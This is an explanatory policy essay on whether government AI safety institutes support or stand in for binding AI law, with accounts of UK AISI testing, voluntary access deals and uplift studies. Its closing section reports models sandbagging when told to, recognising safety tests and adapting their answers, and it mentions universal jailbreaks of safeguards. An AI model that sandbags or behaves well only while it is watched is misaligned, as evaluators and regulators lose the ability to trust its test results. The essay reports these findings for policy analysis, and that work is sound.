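# Do AI safety institutes complement or replace binding AI regulation?

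## What AI safety institutes and binding AI rules are

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models, researches their risks and advises on standards. Most have no power to order a company to do anything. Binding regulation imposes legal duties on those who develop or use AI, backed by penalties or the state's power to stop a product. Britain and the United States announced the first institutes in November 2023. The European Union's AI Act, which the European Commission describes as the world's first comprehensive AI law, entered into force in August 2024.

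People who work on AI policy disagree about how AI safety institutes affect binding regulation. Kore and Dhawan write in *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes* that critics suspect governments may use institutes to delay or replace stricter regulation, while supporters see the institutes as technical infrastructure that helps policymakers make better-informed decisions.

### How the first institutes arose

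*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) traces these institutes to Britain. In April 2023 the British government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce to focus on the most capable general-purpose models of the day, which policymakers call frontier models. It soon renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce. In *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, the science secretary, Michelle Donelan (2023), told a House of Lords committee that the prime minister had announced a more permanent successor, the AI Safety Institute, on 26 October. The institute launched on 2 November, the last day of an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park.

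The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the policy paper that set out the institute's remit, describes it as "not a regulator" and says it "will not determine government regulation". The institute would not certify any system as safe or be responsible for a decision to release one. In the press release for the launch, the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind welcomed the institute warmly, as firms seldom do with a new regulator. The US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, promised that the British institute and a new American one would work "in lockstep".

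Ministers wanted knowledge. Companies did most of the testing of their own most advanced models, and nobody outside could verify the results. Some tests also require secret information about weapons and other security matters that only states hold. The Center for AI Safety, in *National Institutions for AI Safety*, connects the new bodies in Britain, the United States and Singapore with the Collingridge dilemma, an old problem in technology policy: a technology is easiest to control before anyone knows its effects, and hard to change by the time they are clear. A body that gathers evidence quickly shortens the time it takes to learn those effects.

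The British policy paper also described understanding the capabilities and risks of advanced systems as "the first step", and said this understanding would "then inform our regulatory framework for AI". Much of the later argument depends on whether one reads this as a plan for legislating well or as a reason for not legislating yet. The 2023 wording is compatible with both.

### What the institutes do

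Araujo, Fort and Guest compared the institutes that existed by autumn 2024. They found the British, American and Japanese institutes similar enough to group as a "first wave" with three common traits.

The institutes' mandate covers the dangers of advanced models, while other parts of government handle the rest of AI policy, from employment to health care. The institutes are part of government. The British one sits in the science ministry, the American one in the standards agency NIST, and the Japanese one in an agency under the economy ministry. Araujo and colleagues think this status has probably helped institutes negotiate access to models, because a company that refuses a government request may face stronger measures later. If they are right, voluntary testing already depends a little on the possibility of binding law.

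The last trait is technical expertise. The American institute hired Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training models on human feedback, and the British one hired Geoffrey Irving, a leading researcher on AI safety. A small, expert staff without regulatory powers could move fast and avoid the procedures and political fights that come with such powers. By Araujo and colleagues' account, the institutes therefore lacked these powers by design.

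AI safety institutes differ widely in resources and role. In 2024 the British institute had about £100 million to last until 2030, and dozens of researchers. The American one had $10 million for the year and around a dozen staff. Japan had announced that its institute would do no research and development of its own, and Singapore had given the role to its existing Digital Trust Centre. Only the British institute had published much about actual evaluations. The two leading institutes have since changed their names, the American one to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the British one to the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). UK AISI now reports a technical staff of more than 100.

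AI safety institutes mainly evaluate models, by giving them tasks and observing what they can do and how they behave. By May 2024 UK AISI had tested whether models could help with cyberattacks, had expert-level knowledge of chemistry and biology that someone could misuse, or could act on their own in ways that people would struggle to control. It had also tried to bypass models' safeguards through prompts, which is called jailbreaking. Such tests are most useful before a model's release, when the developer can still fix a weakness easily. Testing at this stage is called pre-deployment evaluation.

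The institutes cannot require developers to provide their models, so they rely on voluntary access agreements, which are non-binding and let them test the models. The American institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. UK AISI still has no legal power to compel access and depends on the companies' goodwill, as *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) pointed out in November.

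Araujo and colleagues place three broader functions around this core: research, standards and cooperation. The research is mostly practical. UK AISI released its testing software, Inspect, for anyone to use and has worked on "safety cases", which are structured arguments that a particular system is safe in a particular setting.

An institute comes closest to lawmaking when it works on standards. Araujo and colleagues distinguish developing a standard, which means identifying good practice and writing it down as a guideline, from setting one, which means turning the guideline into a rule that people can act on and that an authority can often enforce. The first-wave institutes have mainly developed standards. Guidelines without legal force can still have wide influence. For example, NIST's voluntary framework for managing AI risk, which predates the American institute, shaped the guidelines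 that Japan wrote for its businesses.

Governments agreed to form an international network of AI safety institutes at a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. According to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the network has completed its first guidance on good practice. The guidance is for outside evaluators and imposes no requirements on developers. It covers matters such as how to choose a benchmark and how to make one test comparable with another.

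### What binding rules do

A voluntary agreement applies only to companies that are willing to sign it, and only for as long as they remain willing. A law also applies to unwilling companies. It sets duties and gives an authority the power to require companies to provide information, and to punish a breach or stop the product.

The EU has all of these tools. Pouget explains in *Institutional Context* that an EU regulation, the strongest form of EU legislation, is binding and applies directly in every member state, while a recommendation is not binding. National authorities must take products off the market if they don't comply, or if they meet every requirement but still turn out to be too dangerous.

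Britain also illustrates the difference, because it has an institute but has not given it such powers. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published in November by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, listed the gaps in Britain's approach, including the lack of statutory access to models, independent verification of safety claims, mandatory incident reporting, and a power to stop. A testing body can obtain some of these by asking, but not a power to stop.

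The EU AI Act sorts AI systems by risk. It bans a few practices outright, including social scoring and the untargeted scraping of images to build facial recognition databases. High-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications or scores exams, will have to meet requirements on data quality, documentation, human oversight and accuracy before they reach the market. Chatbot users must be told that they are dealing with a machine, and deepfakes must be labelled. The Act adds no rules for the great majority of other systems, including spam filters and most video games. Separate rules cover general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of tasks and which other companies use to build their products. Developers must document these models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. If a model is capable enough to be classed as a systemic risk, its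 developer must also assess and reduce large-scale dangers. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives biological and chemical incidents, offensive hacking and loss of control as examples.

Laws of this type deliberately leave the technical detail open. Pouget's example is the Act's requirement for "suitable" risk management measures, which creates an obligation without telling engineers how to meet it. Harmonised standards are meant to supply that detail. These are European technical standards, and the law presumes that a product which meets them complies. A Code of Practice has a similar role for general-purpose models, and developers may follow it to show that they meet their duties. This approach therefore depends on someone knowing how to test well for dangerous capabilities, and passing a law does not create that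 knowledge.

The EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, does much of the work of both a safety institute and a regulator. It has an AI safety unit, represents the EU in the international network, and conducts and commissions research on the risks of advanced models. It is unusual among the institutes because it also supervises general-purpose models under the Act. According to the OECD's *EU AI Office* (2026), it is the only authority competent to supervise the developers of these models across the EU.

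Since August 2026 the EU AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model with access to its source code, order its withdrawal and fine its developer. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026), published a few months earlier, explains that until then the Office could engage with developers informally but not compel them. Araujo and colleagues left the Office out of their first wave of AI safety institutes because of its wider and stronger mandate. In 2024 it was the only body of its kind with an explicit tie to a regulatory process.

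### What it would mean to complement or replace a law

To ask whether institutes "replace" regulation is to ask two things at once, and it helps to keep them apart.

An institute complements binding regulation if its existence makes binding rules more likely, earlier or more effective. It is a functional substitute if it does part of the job of a law without having legal force. For example, an institute might find a flaw in a model's safeguards that the developer then fixes before release, though no statute required either of them to act. An institute is a political substitute if its existence makes a law less likely, later or weaker. Functional substitution need not lead to political substitution. Where no law is expected, a functional substitute may provide most of the oversight.

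An AI safety institute can both complement binding regulation and temporarily substitute for it, as a hypothetical case shows. Suppose a parliament is considering a bill that would require every large model to pass an "adequate" outside test of whether it helps people make pathogens before it goes on sale. The drafters don't know what would be adequate, but the country's institute has spent a year testing models by agreement with their developers, so they copy its method into the bill. The industry minister then cites the same year of smooth cooperation, tells parliament that the matter is in hand, and postpones the bill until after the next election. The institute's work has improved the bill but also delayed it, and during the delay the voluntary testing serves as a political substitute for a binding rule.

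Even in this simple example, the institute delayed the law only if the law would have passed sooner without it. If the bill never had the votes, the institute gave the minister an excuse but did not delay the law. Real cases are harder to judge because nobody can observe what would have happened in a country without its institute.

Evidence can inform all four points in dispute. Two of these are whether institutes delay laws and whether testing works without legal powers. On the first, Araujo and colleagues report a concern that voluntary ties between companies and government may reduce the appetite for effective regulation. On the second, a company being tested without such powers can decide what the tester sees and for how long.

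Laws may also be ineffective if regulators lack technical capacity. Christoph judged the AI Office's unit for systemic-risk models to be small for its task, and the supply of qualified outside evaluators to be even more limited. The remaining dispute is over whether one body should both provide technical expertise and regulate. Araujo and colleagues accept that rules might be technically sounder if the experts and the regulatory powers were in the same agency, but they think most institutes will do better to leave regulation to others, because that makes it easier to work with the companies whose models they need to see.

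## The case that institutes delay or replace binding rules

*Safety first?* (2024), published a few days before the Seoul summit of May 2024, criticised UK AISI, which other governments were copying. Matt Davies, Andrew Strait and Michael Birtwistle wrote it for the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how data and AI affect people. They noted that governments outside the EU and China had declined to write binding rules for advanced AI, and that several had set up safety institutes instead. They wanted to keep UK AISI, but they thought its testing could not replace a law and wanted Parliament to give it more powers.

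### The Ada Lovelace Institute's critique of model testing

By then the institutes had come to study safety mainly by evaluating models. A tester examines GPT-4, for example, rather than ChatGPT or other products that companies build on it. Davies, Strait and Birtwistle accepted that these tests reveal something about what a model can do, but denied that the tests show whether the model, or anything built on it, is safe once people use it.

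Part of the problem is technical. A developer can train a model on the questions testers will ask, or choose tests on which the model does well. Results also go out of date, because small changes to a product can alter its behaviour unpredictably or undo its safeguards. An institute may therefore fall for a "bait-and-switch", in which it examines one version and billions of people use another.

They thought a more fundamental objection was that laboratory tests of a model alone leave much about its safety unknown, because safety depends on the setting and on how people there behave. A regulator assessing a cancer drug knows fairly well who will take it and why, so it can weigh the harm against the benefit. Nobody knows that about a general-purpose model, which may draft emails in one product and answer patients' questions in another.

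Institutes' lack of legal powers makes these problems worse. Testers usually send prompts through the company's interface and read the replies. They cannot inspect the training data, which makes it hard to tell whether a model has abilities that nobody thought to test for. Many evaluators said that existing tests suit companies better than the public, since companies look first at performance and at risks to their own reputation. An institute also cannot stop a release or attach conditions to it, whatever the tests find. The paper compares this to testing new drugs against standards set only by the manufacturer, under a regulator that cannot refuse approval. It argues that "a testing regime is only meaningful with pre-market approval powers underpinned by statute".

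They asked for a law that would compel companies to hand over models, training data and documents, and let UK AISI and sector regulators block a release or withdraw a product. They acknowledged that this would be expensive. Established safety regimes typically cost more than £100 million a year, about as much as UK AISI's entire budget to 2030.

The Ada Lovelace Institute published related research two months later in *Under the radar?* (2024). Its researchers interviewed 16 experts from AI companies, testing firms, universities and civil society groups, who reported that test results do not always change what a company does or whether it releases a model. But the researchers also ranked three possible government uses of evaluations by how workable each was at the time: exploring risks came first, investigating a particular model or company second, and compulsory testing before release last.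 The Institute was therefore asking Parliament to create a power to block products that would depend on the use of testing it considered least workable.

One argument is that regulators need approval powers before testing standards can be set well. In other industries, these powers give regulators the leverage to set standards, and without them, AI testing methods will keep developing to suit companies. This is plausible, though approval powers alone would not be enough. As *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out, a model that can conceal its abilities from testers would defeat a mandatory evaluation too.

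The argument so far is that testing is a poor substitute for a law. Whether institutes also make laws less likely is a separate question, because a poor substitute displaces a law only if people in power treat it as good enough. Critics offer five explanations of how that could happen.

### Ministers can show action without legislating

In *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced Britain's AI safety institute and argued against early legislation. He described dangers ranging from chemical and biological weapons to the loss of human control, and said the public should have "peace of mind". He said Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate" and that the government was "instead" building its own capability to evaluate models.

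Critics argue that launching an institute can take the place of passing a law. When a technology alarms the public, a minister has to respond, and an institute is quick to set up and meets little opposition. They say the launch attracts headlines and reassures people, which makes a bill that would take parliamentary time and upset companies seem less urgent.

The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the technology industry, made a similar charge in 2024 against the US Senate's nine "insight forums", closed meetings on AI that ended in a policy roadmap. Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West, AI Now's directors, said that the forums "functioned as a stalling tactic". They argued that momentum for regulation had gone into a process dominated by industry while the time left to pass a law ran out. The forums can show how an official process absorbs political pressure, but they tested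 no models and are only an analogy for safety institutes.

If institutes delay or replace binding rules, ministers will cite them when asked why there is no law. That alone would be weak evidence, because ministers without a law cite whatever else they have. It would be stronger evidence if a government was preparing a bill and delayed it after its institute opened or reported a success.

The main reply to this and the other explanations is that a government unwilling to legislate would not have legislated anyway. Sunak's speech supports this, since he called his reluctance "a point of principle", a presumption in favour of innovation that he would have held with or without an institute. Critics can answer that a worried public sometimes pushes a reluctant government into passing a law, unless something such as an institute relieves the pressure first. Only the record of a particular government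 can decide between these arguments. Britain's is an obvious one to examine, since *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* records that a proposed Frontier AI Bill had still not passed by early 2026.

### The evidence is never complete

Sunak also asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. Waiting for that understanding delays binding rules if nobody says how much is enough. By the time an institute has studied the current models and reported on them, companies have released stronger ones that raise new questions, and the minister can truthfully say that the government does not know enough yet.

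*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of the evidence people submit to US federal agencies, states that AI is hard to regulate partly because capabilities advance faster than evidence of their impacts. Companies do little to close this gap. In the comments the study examined, businesses supplied no more technical information than other commenters and cited formal literature no more often.

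Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute objected to Sunak's reasoning on the day of the speech. In Oxford Sparks' *Oxford AI experts respond to PM Rishi Sunak speech* (2023), he called its premise "overly bleak", given how much research on AI's social and ethical risks already existed. He also pointed to the EU's 1995 data protection directive and to anti-discrimination law. Legislators could write both well before today's AI because these laws set out how people should be treated, whatever the technology.

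Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) make the fullest version of the argument in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. They recall that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries called for more research to delay regulation, and they see a similar pattern in some recent arguments about AI. More usefully, they distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which limit how they go about it, for example by making them register large models or report incidents. Ignorance can be a fair reason to postpone a substantive rule, but it is a reason to adopt process rules quickly, because governments use them to gather information.

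Casper and colleagues then listed 15 measures that would produce evidence and checked which of them seven jurisdictions had adopted by February 2025. Britain and Canada each had an institute and none of the other 14. The United States had an institute and two partial proposals. Governments that used institutes in place of rules would show this pattern, but so would governments that simply disliked regulation. The EU and South Korea had institutes and at least half of the other measures, in full or in part. An institute is also the first item on the paper's list of things governments should create.

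A better test of whether a government is delaying is how it phrases its conditions for legislating. A government that meant to legislate once it knew enough could say in advance which finding would trigger a bill, while one that was delaying would keep the conditions vague or change them once its safety institute had met them. In early 2024 British ministers said they were open to legislating once further conditions were met, and the Ada Lovelace Institute replied that this risked being "too little, too late".

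Greg Clark, who then chaired the House of Commons science committee, defended Britain's wait to legislate in an interview with PoliticsHome. He said the EU was legislating before it knew what legislation it needed. He thought Britain should speed up if companies were not complying with regulators' approach or if a gap emerged in the regulators' powers. In his view, having a central team that watches for such gaps makes waiting reasonable.

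### An institute that needs goodwill has reason to keep quiet

A company that lets UK AISI test an unreleased model can also delay or withdraw that access. This gives the institute's staff, and the ministers who value the institute, a reason to avoid quarrels with companies. They may word findings gently, stay out of debates about legislation and avoid asking for enforcement powers that companies would resist. The officials who know most about the models' dangers would then be among the least likely in government to argue that a law is needed.

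The worry about access has some basis. Davies, Strait and Birtwistle cited reports in 2024 that three of the four major developers had failed to give UK AISI the early access it had requested to their latest models. In November 2026 Cavanaugh and Camilleri, who think the institute has been highly effective, wrote that its way of working had been "under threat". Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, described it as treading a delicate path while calls for regulation grew louder. Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*, reported in December that Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, had told the BBC that an AI law could cut Britain off from the newest models. His remark shows that fear of losing access can count against legislation, but not that the institute causes that fear, since a country without one would want the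 newest models too.

Signs of this mechanism would include an institute's silence on bills that directly concern it, or milder reports on the companies whose cooperation it most needs. The same signs could also appear because staff hope to work for those companies later. Outsiders will find this mechanism harder to confirm than a delayed bill because most of the relevant conversations are private.

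Dependence can also have the opposite effect, because testers who are tired of asking for access have good reason to want a legal right to it. Even the possibility of stronger measures probably helps them get access, as Araujo and colleagues suggest.

### Models get the attention and products do not

A government that relies on an institute for its AI safety policy may come to think of safety as a property of frontier models. It then spends its money and hires specialists to find out whether a model could help someone build a bioweapon or carry out a cyberattack. Software that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan can harm people today, but the regulators responsible for those fields get no comparable help. When legislators finally draft a bill, it covers the dangers the government has briefed them on.

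Critics have made this complaint since the institutes began. Scientific American's *AI Needs Rules, but Who Will Get to Make Them?* reported that 11 of the organisations attending the Bletchley summit had signed an open letter objecting that it dwelt on possible future risks and overlooked discrimination, economic displacement and exploitation. Alexandra Reeve Givens, a signatory who runs the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American non-profit, feared that a narrow focus on long-term harms would distract policymakers from the ways AI was already affecting people's rights.

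UK AISI's remit has since moved in the direction they feared. Sunak had promised that the institute would explore "all the risks", including bias and misinformation. In *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute*, Thian interpreted its renaming in February 2025 as a shift from reliable and ethical AI towards security threats and crime.

Testing for social harm is also limited elsewhere. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* examined 186 reports that developers published with their models and 248 evaluations by outsiders. It found that developers' reporting on matters such as bias, privacy and labour was sparse and often superficial, and that it was declining in some areas, including environmental impact. This fits the critics' account, but the finding mainly concerns what companies choose to publish and doesn't show whether an institute's priorities influenced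 those choices.

Evidence for this mechanism would include countries where the institute's budget grew while sector regulators' budgets stood still, or where bills about AI in hiring or credit stalled after an institute opened. One objection is that governments can address specific uses of AI and the most capable models at the same time. The EU AI Act, for example, covers both recruitment software and the most capable models. Davies, Strait and Birtwistle also considered the two kinds of work compatible. They wanted UK AISI to develop tests with sector regulators and to study the AI tools that the British government was trying out.

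### Industry offers testing as its price for avoiding law

Companies that expect to be regulated have an interest in choosing the form regulation takes. They can offer a government early access to their models. This gives ministers something to announce, and the companies can end it whenever they like. They can then cite the arrangement as proof that no law is needed, or support a law that only codifies it. Stricter duties, such as those on products already on sale, are no longer discussed.

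In the AI Now Institute's *What normal Americans not AI companies want for AI*, Sarah Myers West describes OpenAI's tactic of calling for regulation with a qualifier, such as "artificial general intelligence" or models above some threshold, that leaves out everything it already sells. Sridhar (2024), in *AI Safety Institutes Crop Up Around the World*, argued that India's plan for an institute without powers would amount to self-regulation if companies could decide for themselves whether to follow its standards. India had no other regulator taking enforcement action on AI in the meantime. Like the Ada Lovelace Institute, she saw institutes as a useful supplement to agencies that can enforce the law.

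This case would be stronger if a company fought a law requiring what it already does voluntarily. Casper and colleagues note that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have publicly committed to risk assessments and staged releases, so a law requiring them would add fairly little work. A company that opposed it anyway would probably be objecting to enforcement. Lobbying papers showing that a company offered testing in exchange for dropping a bill would be stronger evidence.

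In the United States, critics fear a version of this bargain in which Congress passes light federal duties and overrides stricter state laws. On 16 September 2026, after a summer of incidents involving AI agents, 20 organisations and five individuals wrote to the leaders of the Senate, which was drafting a framework for AI. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) signed alongside groups as different as Consumer Reports, the Future of Life Institute and the Institute for Family Studies. The signatories granted that companies had made progress on voluntary agreements, but said the resulting transparency would "continue to fall short" without binding federal standards. They wanted the government to set those standards and to require independent audits of the models. They also asked Congress not to "eliminate strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal standards".

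The signatories wanted more outside testing and wanted it to be compulsory, but they did not accuse CAISI or any other institute of holding up a law. One could reply that voluntary testing prepares companies for a law, since those that already submit to tests have less to lose when the tests become mandatory. Voluntary testing may also be the most that a given government will accept. The Trump administration took office promising to cut back oversight of AI, and in June 2026 it set up the first federal review of frontier models, on a voluntary basis. Liu (2026), writing for the Federation of American Scientists, calls this an important shift in American regulation. The review is weak compared with a binding statute but substantial given what the administration had promised, and its weakness only counts against it if Congress would otherwise have passed a statute.

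## The case that institutes make binding rules possible

A single line of law can require developers to assess and reduce systemic risk, but the officials who enforce it have to decide what counts as a systemic risk, how to find one and how much risk is too much. Defenders of AI safety institutes say a parliament can't settle these questions in a bill, and that institutes are well placed to answer them.

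Variengien and Martinet (2024) made this argument in *AI Safety Institutes*, published on the OECD's AI policy site. They noted that developers had no standard approach to testing their own models, and they expected institutes to build up the knowledge that policies and standards would draw on. Most specifically, they suggested that institutes could agree across countries on compatible thresholds for the AI rules that apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. Institutes could also help governments decide what level of risk from a model is intolerable.

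The British government made a similar promise when it founded its institute. Its *AI Safety Institute overview* describes the institute's mission as building what people need to understand the risks of advanced AI and "enable its governance". At the launch, the government also promised "technical tools for governance and regulation", such as a way to check training data for bias.

Araujo and colleagues describe evaluations as tests whose results should lead to actions chosen in advance. Many legal rules have the same form, requiring a developer to take a certain step if its model can do a certain thing. An institute without powers can find out whether the model can do it, and a statute can then require the step.

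### What a rule needs before anyone can enforce it

To enforce a duty to assess and reduce systemic risk, a regulator needs a measurable definition of the risk, a test for it, a threshold, people who can run the test, and a record of the results. Institutes have worked on all five, though not equally well.

"Systemic risk" is too vague to measure, so testers need a more specific question, such as how much a model helps an untrained person plan a dangerous laboratory procedure. *Best Practice* (2026), a guide for outside evaluators from the institutes' International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, covers this step in detail. It recommends that evaluators define what they are measuring before they start, list what they are leaving out, and explain why the chosen tasks are relevant to the real world.

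UK AISI can supply tests. By December 2025 it had studied more than 30 frontier systems, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the first public account of its two years of testing. It has two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each, one for chemistry and one for biology. It also asks models to write full laboratory procedures, lets them operate freely on simulated computer networks, and runs studies with human volunteers. Keeping the questions private partly answers the complaint that developers can train their models on the test.

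Institutes have done less about thresholds. UK AISI provides human baselines for comparison. People with doctorates or equivalent experience scored 38% on its biology questions and 48% on its chemistry questions, and the best models now score far higher. A baseline helps legislators interpret a model's score, but how much risk to accept is a political choice, and an institute that made that choice for everyone would be regulating. According to UK AISI's summary, France's institute advises evaluators to find out first what decision their work will inform and which results would change it.

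Cavanaugh and Camilleri want UK AISI to help set requirements for private testing firms. Britain's national accreditation service could then certify firms that meet them, which would give a future regulator a list of qualified testers. Keeping experts inside government is harder. Chris Canal, who runs the testing firm EquiStamp and has worked with the British government and the EU, told Axios (*Inside Europe's lessons on AI safety as U.S. rules loom*) that several times, British officials he was working with had abruptly left for OpenAI.

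The public record of results is limited. UK AISI acknowledged in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that it had previously shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies. The full *Frontier AI Trends Report* pools results and avoids comparing named developers, so a regulator could not use it to bring a case against any of them. Canada's institute would like evaluators to publish much more, except for details that could help an attacker. The Government of Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* calls good reporting a prerequisite for "meaningful oversight".

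### Shared software and joint tests

If a developer reports that its model failed a dangerous task, a regulator needs to be able to run the same task and get the same result. UK AISI's free testing software, Inspect, makes this easier. Testers write a task in a common format, and the software runs it on a model and grades the response. It also provides sandboxes, computing environments where an AI agent can act without affecting anything outside.

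Other testers have adopted Inspect. Apollo Research, a British firm that tests frontier models, tried it for three months and then abandoned its own system. The AI Security Institute quotes Apollo's reason, that Inspect had "features which would take us months to build ourselves". Apollo also argued in *Apollo is adopting Inspect* that the benefits grow with the number of users, because people who share a format can share tasks. The institute reports that more than 240 people have contributed to the main code. Other government bodies also use Inspect, including several national institutes, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri.

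Shared testing software is probably the institutes' most useful contribution to law so far, and they needed no legal power to provide it. A new regulator, or a small firm hoping to work for one, can start with tools that would otherwise have taken months to write. But shared software does not make a test meaningful, because two laboratories can run the same poor test and get identical results.

The network has also practised testing together. The Australian Government's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) describes a joint exercise on AI agents, systems that plan and carry out tasks using tools. Britain, Singapore and Japan led the exercise, which covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. The EU also took part, so institutes without enforcement powers worked alongside a body that has them. Joint exercises matter for enforcement because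 a company facing a penalty will look for another laboratory that got a different result.

### From a threat to a threshold

The case for institutes is easiest to judge by following one example all the way through, such as the fear that a model could help someone without scientific training make a biological weapon.

Canal told Axios that researchers start from a specific threat and historical data about it. They then measure uplift, which is how much AI adds to what a bad actor could do, and ask whether that uplift amounts to a risk to society as a whole. Testers give volunteers without expertise a harmless task that draws on similar skills. One group uses a model and the other has only the internet.

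The UK AI Security Institute has done this for one step of the process. It asked non-experts to write a laboratory procedure for recovering a virus. The odds that a volunteer wrote a feasible one were 4.7 times higher with a frontier model than with the internet alone (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

The figure of 4.7 is a ratio of odds, which a legislator could easily misread as a ratio of success rates. If 10% of the internet group had succeeded, their odds would be 1 to 9, and multiplying these by 4.7 gives a success rate of about 34% (24% or 47% at the ends of the interval). If 40% had succeeded, the same ratio would mean a rise to 76%. A statute that cited only the ratio would therefore not distinguish between these very different situations.

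If the statute demanded extra safeguards for any model that at least tripled a novice's odds, the best estimate of 4.7 would meet the threshold, but the developer's lawyers would point out that the interval reaches down to 2.8. The drafters would have to specify whether the best estimate or the lower bound counts. If they chose the lower bound, testers would need larger studies, since more volunteers generally give a narrower interval.

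They would also have to specify the comparison group. If the law compared each new model with the tools novices already use, including last year's model, each release might add little and pass while the total help from AI kept growing. Comparing each model with the internet alone avoids this, provided that testers can still give the comparison group internet access without AI.

Even then, much more is needed to make a weapon than a feasible written procedure. UK AISI has checked some AI-written procedures in a real laboratory, and it reports that novices with access to a model can succeed at hard laboratory tasks. Someone would still have to argue that success at those tasks is evidence of the threat, and a court might ask for that argument.

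Legislators could still set a threshold on imperfect evidence, as they do for other hazards. But without a study like UK AISI's, they would have nothing to compare their chosen number to. This supports the defenders' view more strongly than any general claim about informed policy.

### What testing can tell legislators

Some institute findings bear on whether to have a rule as well as how to word it. The most relevant concern safeguards, the measures meant to stop a model from answering dangerous requests. UK AISI found a universal jailbreak, one that works across many harmful requests, for every system it tested, but the effort required varied widely. For biological misuse, its experts needed 10 minutes to jailbreak one system and more than seven hours to jailbreak another released six months later.

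In data from a public attack competition, a model's capability explained less than 10% of the variation in its resistance to attack. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) concluded that a safeguard's strength depended mostly on how much effort the company put into it. AISI did not present this as an argument for legislation, but it is a good one. Because protection depends mostly on effort, and some companies make much less effort than others, a legal duty could improve protection. Measuring how many hours a skilled attacker needs to defeat a safeguard also gives lawmakers a measure to use in defining that duty.

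Cyber results suggest that numbers written into statutes can quickly become outdated. In November 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the estimate had fallen to 4.7 months by February 2026, and that two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, substantially exceeded both trends. Over two years, the first rate multiplies task length by eight and the second by about 34. A legislature that fixed a task length in an act could find every new model above it before the act took effect. It would do better to put the duty in the act and leave the figure out, but it would then need a technical body to set and revise the figure.

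### How far institute work has reached official texts

The best-documented influence of the institutes' work so far has been on guidance. At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the network's members discussed where they agreed on testing, and the following February they published a list of agreed practices and open questions. The July 2026 guide followed, building on an earlier NIST document, AI 800-2. The Australian government published the guidance on its own site on 24 July as *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026), for organisations that assess models for governments and businesses. Work by several institutes became official advice in about eight months, which is quick for an international process.

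The link to binding law is weaker. In a footnote to the guide, the network points out that the EU's Code of Practice requires evaluations to be valid and reproducible. An evaluator who follows the guide will therefore be better prepared to satisfy the Code, which is a modest way for institutes to make a law more effective. But this is not evidence that institutes shaped the Code. Variengien and Martinet described common thresholds as a future possibility for institutes. A statute that adopted an institute's test or threshold would be much stronger evidence for their case.

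Timing also counts against the strongest version of the argument, that legislators need institutes before they can pass a law. The EU AI Act entered into force less than a year after the first institute opened and almost two years before the network finished its guide. Institutes may still greatly affect whether regulators can enforce a law.

Institutes' work can also enter law through international standards. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, urges institutes to take their testing work to the bodies that write these standards, including the joint AI committee of the two main international standards organisations. Araujo and colleagues thought institutes would mostly contribute speed and resources to standards bodies, which consult widely and are often slow.

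At San Diego, the network stopped calling itself a network of AI safety institutes and became one for "measurement, evaluation and science", according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Its guide is far more about trust and confident adoption than about restraining anyone. Critics could take this as a retreat from oversight. Defenders can answer that regulators lack measurement, and that a method works equally well whether the person using it wants to buy a model or ban it.

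### Whether the science can carry legal weight

A more serious objection is that testing is too immature for a law to depend on. Much of the evidence for this comes from the institutes themselves.

The network's guide covers only automated tests, mostly of what models can do. It leaves out human uplift studies, attacks on safeguards, tests of agents, tests of how a model tends to behave, and how to interpret results. The biological example above therefore depends on two kinds of test for which the institutes have not yet published joint guidance. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) raises the same concern as the Ada Lovelace Institute, that much of the research has examined models rather than the applications built on them.

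Scores also depend on the tester's skill. UK AISI spent two weeks improving the tools and instructions it gave one model and raised its score on a set of cyber tasks by nearly 10 percentage points. If a legal threshold fell in that range, the same model could be legal or illegal depending on who tested it, and its developer would have a reason to choose a less skilled tester.

Models can also distort test results. UK AISI found that some could deliberately underperform when told to, a behaviour called sandbagging, and that its methods for detecting this worked less well on a larger model doing a more complex task. When it published the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, it had not seen a model sandbag unprompted during testing. But models could already sometimes tell a test from real use, and a model that recognises a test may behave well only until the test ends. By December 2026, OpenAI was saying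 that its newer models could often tell the difference, according to AIAIAI.FYI's news summary *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

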